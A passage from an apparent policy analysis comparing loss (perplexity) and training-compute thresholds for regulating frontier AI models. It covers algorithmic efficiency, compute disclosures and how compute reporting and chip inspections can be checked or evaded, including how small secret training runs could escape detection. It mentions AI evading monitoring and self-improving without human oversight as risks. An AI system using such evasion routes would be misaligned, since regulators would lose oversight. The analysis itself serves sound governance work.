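Loss of B = −(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 0.15 × ln 0.15) ≈ 0.42

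Model B has lower loss but makes 50% more mistakes than Model A. The preprint shows that, in general, a new model that is more confident than the old one has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify the added confidence. A more cautious new model, such as A, can have higher perplexity even though it is more accurate.

The preprint also proves that if a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, predicts some long sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity and still makes a mistake. The proof does not establish how often this happens in ordinary text.

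Neither result is a strong objection to a cap at 0.70. A large held-out set averages over many predictions, and base models from one developer are unlikely to differ greatly in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The results matter more for close calls, where they give a regulator another reason not to treat a base model at 0.699 as more dangerous than one at 0.701.

### How compute does on the same tests

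Sara Hooker, then head of the lab Cohere For AI, wrote the best-known critique of compute as a trigger, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called the thresholds of the time shortsighted and expected them to fail. Small models kept overtaking much larger ones on public leaderboards. Developers could also improve a finished model with better data, tools or longer reasoning, which would add little to its recorded training compute. Hooker thought governments overestimated how well anyone could predict a model's abilities from its scale, and recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

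Part of this evidence concerns model size rather than compute. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (2024) is far better than BLOOM with 176 billion (2022), but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 0.37 trillion for BLOOM. By the standard formula, Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and BLOOM took 3.9 × 10^23, so in this case more compute produced the better model.

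Hooker's argument about improvements after training has held up much better. o1 appeared only months later and got much of its ability from such methods. Soon afterwards, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries rested on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI. In December 2026, Anthropic's disclosure about the compute behind its Claude models gave critics their clearest example of models that compute thresholds miss.

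In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler proposed a more modest use of compute, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They thought that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. A first filter can still be useful if it raises false alarms, but not if it misses many dangerous models, and recent evidence suggests that compute thresholds do miss them.

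OpenAI does not publish training compute, so a comparison with Kaplan's figures has to use estimates. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said it had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, but it inferred that figure from benchmark scores, so the figure is not independent evidence about how compute relates to ability.

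The training compute for o1 and o3 includes reinforcement learning (RL) as well as the base model's training. OpenAI plots o1 and GPT-4o as a single point on its chart, which suggests that they share a base model. RL probably added about 1 per cent to the training total of the first reasoning models. OpenAI reported another tenfold increase in RL training for o3, which would still leave the total below 5 × 10^25 FLOP if its base model was of similar size.

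| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 × 10^25 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Slightly more than GPT-4o | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Probably below 5 × 10^25 | 0.902 | 149 |

Suppose a regulator wanted to examine every model that scores 140 or more. This threshold is invented, but it separates o1 and o3 from the other two models.

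| Trigger | Models it flags | Models it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | GPT-4.5 | o1, o3 | GPT-4.5 |
| Loss below 0.88 | GPT-4.5 | o1, o3 | GPT-4.5 |
| Compute above 10^25 | All four | None | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Loss below 0.905 | All four | None | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |

The two measures misrank these models in exactly the same way. Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a fair criticism of loss, but it gives no reason to go back to compute. GPT-5 is also newer and stronger than GPT-4.5 but has a higher loss, at 0.893, and Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it used less training compute.

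Compute has an advantage in theory because a legal total can include RL, as those in the EU and California do, while a base model's loss cannot reflect it. Including RL made almost no difference for o1, where 1 per cent more compute came with 15.5 more points on the index. It makes more difference now. xAI's chart for Grok 4, presented in July 2025, showed about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so a legal total would be about twice the pretraining figure.

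No law counts the compute used to run a model toward its compute total. The first reasoning models generated perhaps 30 times as much text per problem as their predecessors, and much of their advantage came from this extra text. A user who pays for longer reasoning gets a more capable system without any change in the model's loss or its training compute.

Perplexity and compute probably differ most as measures over 2026, because better pretraining methods lower perplexity without increasing training compute. OpenAI has not released the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or either Astra model, so nobody outside the company can check whether compute would have ranked them correctly by dangerous capability.

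### Cyber attacks

Loss has tracked dangerous capability better than compute has, but only for models from one developer and only in 2026. It ranks GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the same order as both outside evaluators did. OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex are a reason not to use loss alone. A loss trigger loose enough to include GPT-5.3-Codex, such as 0.88, would also have included GPT-4.5 a year earlier. OpenAI would then have had to run some unnecessary tests, but the trigger would have done little other harm.

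The case for compute is weak because the laws' thresholds do not depend on cyber skill, and reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could greatly increase that skill with a small part of a model's total compute.

Governance decisions need not rely on either measure for long, because direct tests of hacking are cheap to run once someone has built a cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for taking over AISI's hardest network was $168. But ranges are expensive to build, and models soon outgrow them, as both Astra models have already outgrown this one. Falling loss is most useful as a sign of when evaluators should have the next range ready.

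### Biological weapons

For chatbots, neither measure tracks dangerous capability well. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Low" for biological threats and o1 "Medium", although the two models have the same loss and differ little in compute. It also rated GPT-4.5 "Medium", with a loss of 0.876. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" as a precaution, although GPT-5 had a higher loss (0.893) and used less compute than GPT-4.5. A loss or compute threshold set between these last two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

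Another problem with OpenAI's loss figures is that they come from code. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's software without learning any virology. O'Brien and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models with similar general ability can differ greatly in dangerous knowledge. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and removed text about dangerous biology from the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did about as well on unrelated tests, and the training runs were the same size. Neither total compute nor loss on general text could have distinguished the filtered models from the unfiltered ones.

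Perplexity looks more promising for models trained on DNA, provided that the evaluator measures it on the right sequences. The developers of Evo 2 (2025), a large genome model, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and the model then predicted such sequences poorly. Training its largest version took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, more than 20 times the threshold for biology models in the revoked US executive order, so the compute trigger would have fired regardless of which data the developers left out.

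Black and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned Evo 2 on a small collection of viral sequences, using very little additional compute. This lowered the model's perplexity on other viruses and restored a modest part of the missing ability. A perplexity test on viral sequences would have detected the change. An official evaluator could keep the test sequences tightly secured and report only the score. For chatbots, however, there is no good substitute for having experts test what the model can help people do.

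### Automated AI research

Evidence is scarcest on the risk that most worries Kaplan and Pachocki. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and the main warning sign would be an AI that could replace AI researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a test called InnovationEval and finds that AI cannot yet automate this research. Until some models clearly can, nobody can count how many of them a perplexity or compute threshold would have missed.

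Evaluators can measure how much AI helps human researchers, but they can't always publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, strongly suspects that the full version contains loss figures, but says he is guessing.

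Pretraining loss would be a natural figure to watch for the danger that models become capable AI researchers, because a developer's loss is the product of its pretraining research. If loss suddenly starts falling faster, something may have made that research more productive. Cotra and Denain measured a sevenfold acceleration of this kind at OpenAI, although Pachocki attributes most of it to human research and investment in compute. For this danger, the rate of change is more informative than the level. A trigger could require a developer to explain any sharp acceleration, which would avoid having to guess the loss at which a model becomes a capable researcher.

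The loss level is harder to interpret. OpenAI staff credited Codex with ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Codex was running on a different model, with its own loss, while they built Astra. Developers also use RL to train much of what a research assistant does, such as writing code and running long experiments.

Compute is more relevant to the danger of AI speeding up AI research than to the other dangers, but as a resource for experiments. Kaplan says it may still be the most important resource for AI research, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A legal threshold on a single training run does not measure the total compute used for experiments. A company could run thousands of automated experiments, each far below 10^25 FLOP, and use the results to design a much better model. Kaplan would therefore directly track how much AI speeds up AI research, along with pretraining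 loss, overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring.

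## How better algorithms shift each threshold

The experiments that Kaplan wants to track lead to better training methods, which weaken a fixed compute threshold. Methods that improve post-training also weaken a fixed perplexity threshold.

### The efficiency factor

The basic scaling law describes a single set of methods. Adding an efficiency factor, A, allows for improvement:

L = E + a(A × C)^(-b)

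Effective compute is A × C, where C is the compute used in training and A is the efficiency of the training methods. A is 1 for the methods researchers used to fit the curve. If a developer later reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, A is 3.

In the invented example with a floor of 0.50, a run of 10^26 FLOP gives a loss of 0.75. If A triples every year, a run of the same size gives a loss of 0.71 after one year and 0.68 after two. A regulator who counted only operations could not distinguish the three runs.

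A developer can also use the gain to save compute. A result that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At that point, a developer could match a model that the American laws only just cover today with a ninth of the compute those laws set as their threshold. About a month later, the same result would also need less compute than the EU's threshold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in two ways. The first is the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which a legislator can use to estimate how soon a compute threshold will stop covering a known kind of model. The second is the rise in capability at a given compute budget, which shows how strong the models just below the threshold will become.

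### How fast efficiency rises

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. According to EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

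*The Price of Progress* (2025) used the cost of running finished models, and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year. It then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a gain of about 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with an estimate for training and a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about 4 times a year, and remarks on how closely the three agree. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first two estimates measure different things and the third is an informed guess.

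Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher and less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on risks from advanced AI, gives the highest figure. For each score on a public capability index, the analysis takes the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line to the fall in compute over time. A weighted average of these lines gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, which would halve the compute needed every two months.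 The author chose the weights subjectively, and the data exclude proprietary models whose compute nobody can estimate well. Some individual scores gave falls of 16- to 26-fold a year, according to the discussion of the estimate.

| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed in two years for a result that needs 10^26 now | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
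| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| Epoch AI, if tenfold | 10 times | 10^24 | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 3 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues scored how well models predicted text, so their estimate is the closest to the A in the formula. MIRI scored finished models, so its figure includes gains from post-training. MIRI's figure also measures how quickly others match a level that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because followers can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs.

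A gain of about 3 times a year is therefore a reasonable working figure for pretraining loss, but it is probably too low for the capability of finished models. The last column shows how much time a legislature gains by cutting a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, which is about two years at the lower rates and less than one year at MIRI's rate.

### Whether the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that A varies with the size of the run, although the formula treats it as a single number. Ho and colleagues' work implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a factor of 10. They credited other innovations in the literature with less than another factor of 10.

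A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years works out to about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain over the same period is about 1.5-fold a year. Further experiments suggested that much of the difference came from methods that help large runs more than small ones. The measured gain therefore depends heavily on which older method researchers compare against and at what scale.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can grow with scale. Switching from a dense model to a mixture of experts might improve efficiency by only 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4 times in a run of 10^25. If so, higher thresholds would go out of date faster than lower ones, so the American threshold of 10^26 would lose its meaning sooner than the EU's 10^23. A small developer would also gain less from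 the same discovery than a large one.

If the compute threshold is a cap, algorithmic efficiency would probably rise somewhat more slowly than most estimates suggest. Those estimates come from years in which developers were enlarging their training runs, and each enlargement made the newest methods look better. Under a cap, the runs would stay the same size.

Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of the efficiency gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han reached a similar conclusion. A good data set can help developers of many sizes, and one that leaks or is sold could give a competitor several years of efficiency gains at once.

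### Calculating effective compute

Effective compute answers the question of how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. A developer can calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a reference method and train models of several sizes with it.
2. Fit a scaling curve to their losses.
3. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
4. Find the point on the reference curve with that loss, and read off the compute.

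Suppose a new model reaches a loss of 0.80 after 10^25 FLOP of training. On the invented reference curve used above, the old method would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that loss. The new model's effective compute is therefore 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and A is 3.

Converting loss to effective compute magnifies small measurement errors. If the true loss were 0.79, the effective compute would be 3.8 × 10^25, a quarter more. The reference curve also becomes less reliable over time. Nobody trains very large models with old methods, so the developer has to extend the curve ever further beyond its last data point.

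Davidson describes a version of this calculation that AI companies probably use. In the example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain appears to be 3.3 times. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Over two years, the first rate compounds to about 11 times and the second to about 6. The second rate is the better guide to how a fixed compute cap would weaken over time.

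A limit on effective compute, calculated this way, is a limit on loss expressed in different units. Each loss corresponds to exactly one point on the reference curve, so two base models with the same loss have the same effective compute. GPT-4o and o1 would be indistinguishable on this scale too. The companies that once promised new tests after each doubling or quadrupling of effective compute had to watch for post-training gains separately or calculate effective compute from benchmark results instead of loss.

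Effective compute is still a useful unit because a rule can, for example, limit a model to ten times the effective compute of the last tested model without specifying a loss. The rule would have to specify the reference method, the test text, and who may change them.

### The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP each. This gave outsiders their first firm evidence of how far efficiency gains had undermined the American threshold. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need, and that much of the models' recent improvement came from better algorithms.

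*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the count includes post-training and RL. A figure for pretraining alone could have left out an RL run large enough to push the legal total above the threshold. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute it used to generate training data, or whether any of the models learned from a larger one whose training falls outside the count.

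McCandlish said "most" and did not list the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models from public clues, guesses in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models are above the line, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it, and possibly Opus 5.0. Before the disclosure, Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If his new guess is right, that estimate was at least three times too high, and a regulator who relied on it would have wrongly placed those models above the legal threshold.

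Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a Claude model just under the 10^26 FLOP threshold used at most five times as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, three years of progress would make that compute 27 times as effective. By this rough comparison, better algorithms contributed far more than extra compute.

Across the whole industry, however, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and raw compute accounts for about 60 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. MIT CSAIL's account of the work by Ho and colleagues similarly reports that compute should remain responsible for most progress as long as budgets rise at least fourfold each year. So Anthropic's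 figures do not show that larger runs have stopped helping. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心, and Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Kaplan goes further and predicts that even a developer that didn't limit the speed of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. If that is right, a capable developer could choose to stay permanently outside the American laws.

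Since June, Anthropic's proposed remedy has been to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. According to ifeng, McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more Claude models now, but if algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP models while staying below it in about two years. The disclosure also matters for any agreement that relies on monitoring chips, since smaller training runs are easier to hide.

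### What a fixed loss keeps out

A better pretraining method doesn't weaken a limit on loss. If algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer can reach a loss of 0.75 with a third of the compute, but a trigger set at that loss still applies. Legislators would not have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress or revise the threshold each time someone found a better method.

Post-training changes how capable a model is at a given loss. The model pairs below have nearly the same loss but different scores on Anthropic's capability index. Losses from the two companies aren't comparable.

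| Earlier and later model | Time between them | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 11 months | 0.904 and 0.902 | 127 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 0.279 for both | 130 and 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 2 months | 0.250 and 0.248 | 169.9 and 174.6 |

The first two pairs come from Kaplan's argument against relying on loss. They span the arrival of reasoning models, which may have been an unusually large step. The third pair suggests that the drift continued in 2026, but two months is too short to give a reliable yearly rate. Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year for open models is lower and covers more models, so it is the better starting point for a rule that must last several years.

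The relationship between loss and capability has also changed within one company. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's index score rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely moved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by about 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.141. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic did not test all the models in the same configuration, but there is no sign that the score rose faster when the loss fell faster.

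METR found the same mismatch in other data. It now estimates the acceleration in OpenAI's loss at 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, and that OpenAI's models have improved on this and on loss at different times. On this account, OpenAI advanced from 2024 to 2025 mainly by getting more from long reasoning, and in 2026 mainly by improving its base models.

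METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. If it holds, a loss cap would work best in a period like 2026, when base models are driving progress. A cap could also bring back the pattern of 2024 and 2025. Lorica notes Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of RL.

### Cheaper training, more developers

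In a few years, many more companies will be able to reach a loss that only a few can reach today. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year and the rental price stays the same, reaching the same loss would cost about $15 million after two years and $5 million after three. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

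As algorithms improve, a perplexity trigger set for today's leading laboratories would gradually come to cover smaller companies, and eventually universities. If the danger lies in what a model can do, they should be covered, since a model that can attack a hardened network is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. But a laboratory of twenty people would struggle to carry out duties designed for a company with thousands of employees. The $500 million revenue test in the American laws would exempt many of these developers from the heavier duties, whether the laws used perplexity or compute.

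Compute thresholds also cover more models over time, in their case because growing budgets let more developers pass 10^25 FLOP, including some whose models are by then well behind the frontier. A compute threshold therefore errs in two ways, missing models that efficient developers train with less compute and covering a growing number of ordinary models.

### Spacing limits when the floor is unknown

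A series of caps, such as Pachocki proposes, needs a decision about how far apart the limits should be. The irreducible loss, E, makes this difficult. Rearranging the formula gives the multiple of effective compute needed to go from a loss of L1 to a lower loss of L2:

Multiple = ((L1 − E) ÷ (L2 − E))^(1/b)

Lowering the loss from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 takes more effective compute if the floor is higher. If the exponent b is 0.15 and the floor is 0.50, the part of the loss above the floor has to shrink from 0.261 to 0.200, which takes about 6 times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.60, it has to shrink from 0.161 to 0.100, which takes about 24 times. When effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, reaching 0.70 takes about eight months with the lower floor and about fourteen with the higher one.

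The exponent b is uncertain too. With a floor of 0.50, the multiple would be about 14 if b were 0.10 and about 4 if b were 0.20. OpenAI's published losses do little to narrow this range, because the company has not released the compute used to reach them. However, E must be below 0.732, the internal model's published loss on OpenAI's code.

Evenly spaced limits look orderly on a chart but correspond to very uneven amounts of progress:

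| Step in loss | Effective compute needed if E is 0.50 | Effective compute needed if E is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 to 0.73 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.73 to 0.70 | 2.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.70 to 0.67 | 3 times | 11 times |
| 0.67 to 0.64 | 3.6 times | 42 times |

Limits should therefore get closer together as the loss falls. A rule-maker could space them so that each is separated from the next by the same multiple of effective compute. If that multiple is ten, the next limit after 0.761 would be 0.685 with a loss floor of 0.50, or 0.714 with a floor of 0.60.

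Underestimating the floor is riskier than overestimating it. If the rule-maker assumes a floor of 0.50 and the true floor is 0.60, the limit at 0.685 allows about 70 times the effective compute before anyone has to stop and check, instead of the intended ten. If the rule-maker assumes 0.60 and the true floor is 0.50, the limit at 0.714 allows only about 4 times, so checks happen more often than planned. A cautious rule-maker should therefore assume a fairly high floor, set only the next limit or two, and then revise the estimate as new models add points to the curve.

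The spacing between limits also has to allow for the unused methods that build up under a cap. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. With a floor of 0.50, laboratories that spend a year at 0.761 while their methods become 3 times more efficient could reach 0.72 as soon as the cap lifts, without using more compute. If their methods become 10 times more efficient, they could reach about 0.68, which is past a next limit of 0.70, so that limit has to be in force before the cap lifts.

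### What AI-assisted research could do to the rate

All these estimates cover years when people did most of the research. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

Davidson explains that economists and forecasters model algorithmic progress using a quantity called r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI does the research, better algorithms also increase research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Progress then keeps accelerating if r is above 1. It slows down if r is below 1, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the researchers improve.

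In a period of rapid AI research, efficiency would improve much faster than companies could build new data centres, so methods that help only in larger training runs would contribute less. Replacing Davidson's gain of 3.3 times with the fixed-compute figure of 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. If research effort had tripled over the same year, r would fall from 1.1 to 0.83, below the dividing line. These numbers are only illustrative, and Davidson expects the actual correction to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their compute has grown much.

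Evidence that AI has already raised the rate of algorithmic progress is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 analysis of OpenAI's Codex software, which found that the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent in a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark for reproducing research results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. Both findings concern engineering or repeating known work more than finding new training methods.

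OpenAI's falling loss is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research than it seems. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the scaling problems, applying the accumulated ideas and then using the spare compute could have produced a steep fall without much help from AI. gw does not claim that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If gw is right, the fall also shows what happens when a company finally uses an overhang.

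Suppose AI-run research raised the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 30-fold. A result that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 3 × 10^24 a year later, and a legislature that reviewed its compute threshold once a year would always be far behind. A loss threshold would keep its meaning for base models, but developers would reach it sooner. With a loss floor of 0.50 and no growth in compute, loss would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in about six months instead of nineteen.

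A regulator could detect such a change early if companies published the second of Davidson's two calculations. Each company would train a model with its newest methods, using the same amount of compute as last year, and report how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it.

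## How each measure can be verified and evaded

A regulator can rely on a company's report of its compute or loss only if someone else can check it. Outsiders can estimate compute from its physical traces, but they need the company's cooperation at every stage to check loss.

| Stage | Compute, from outside | Compute, with company records | Loss, with access to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Chip sales, power connections, building permits | Planned budget | Forecast from smaller runs |
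| During the run | Power use, cloud accounts | Job logs showing which chips ran what | Scores of saved checkpoints |
| After the run | Rough estimates from a model's price and speed | Training logs and bills | Score of the final base model on unseen text |

### Following the chips

Governments know more about who buys AI chips than about what the buyers do with them. The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. This creates records of buyers abroad, but smuggling leaves large gaps in those records. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

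Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the biggest ones from satellite images and permits. In the EU, most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 AI chips, already have to report their energy use every year. However, a regulator cannot tell from a yearly electricity total whether the chips were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

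Heim and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, even if it never looks at the customer's code. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs. It had not adopted the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Checks on cloud customers would miss any developer that trains on its own chips.

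The revoked order required owners to report large clusters as well. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A developer taking three months could have used a third as many chips and avoided reporting the cluster, but would still have had to report the model.

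Other proposals would use the chips themselves for verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. That would help against smuggling, but would not show what a chip was computing. Yo Shavit proposed a fuller system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed record of its training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read their logs, and repeat parts of the training to check that it produced those weights. No country requires this, and it would work only if the inspectors knew where nearly all the chips were.

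### How many chips a run needs

The chip-based formula for compute can be turned round to give the size of the cluster:

Chips = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

For 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, on chips that can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40 per cent utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

The peak speed is about that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Such a chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

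| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A site that draws 450 megawatts needs its own substations and is easy to see from space, whereas many ordinary commercial data centres draw 4.5 megawatts. Newer chips perform more operations per second and per watt, so the actual chip counts and power draws are lower. A developer that trains for six months instead of three also needs only half as many chips.

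Random inspections also become much less effective as runs get smaller. Suppose a country has a million registered AI chips and a secret run uses 32,000 of them. Inspectors who check 92 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from the run. If the run uses 3,200 chips, they have to check about 935 for the same chance.

### Efficient training and "Plan A"

As algorithms improve, dangerous models can be trained with fewer chips, which moves them down this table. A result that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 3,600 in two years if efficiency triples every year, or 320 if it rises tenfold every year. The training run would then fall outside an agreement that covers only large clusters, even if every inspection worked as intended.

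Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models prompted a discussion on 5 December 2026 of "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI development. According to backslashN, the plan would publish advances in algorithms, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. The world would have to make enough progress under the plan before smaller, unmonitored clusters became dangerous. backslashN thinks those clusters may soon be dangerous, or may be already.

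Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more narrowly that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. If frontier models take less compute than people thought, a secret project can start with fewer chips. If algorithms are also easier to improve, the number of chips it needs falls faster, and a plan that publishes every advance would let the secret project use those improvements too.

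Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These figures are guesses, but the most dangerous models may be among the exceptions to McCandlish's statement.

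Nesov's reply may not hold for long. By those figures, a secret project would need about 32,000 chips to match Fable 5.0 now, and about 11,000 once efficiency triples again. Even 32,000 is less than a quarter of the median estimate for the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

Outsiders can learn little about compute after a run, as the same exchange shows. Nesov had estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models partly from what Anthropic would have to charge to make a reasonable profit on them. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimated number of H100-class chips used for the original training, from 50,000 to 25,000, and changed the assumptions about number format, utilisation and model size to fit. Several combinations of assumptions can explain the same price, so a regulator needs the training logs.

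### What a loss check needs

To check a reported loss, an evaluator needs the base model, text the developer has not trained on, and evidence that the developer's products are built on the model it handed over.

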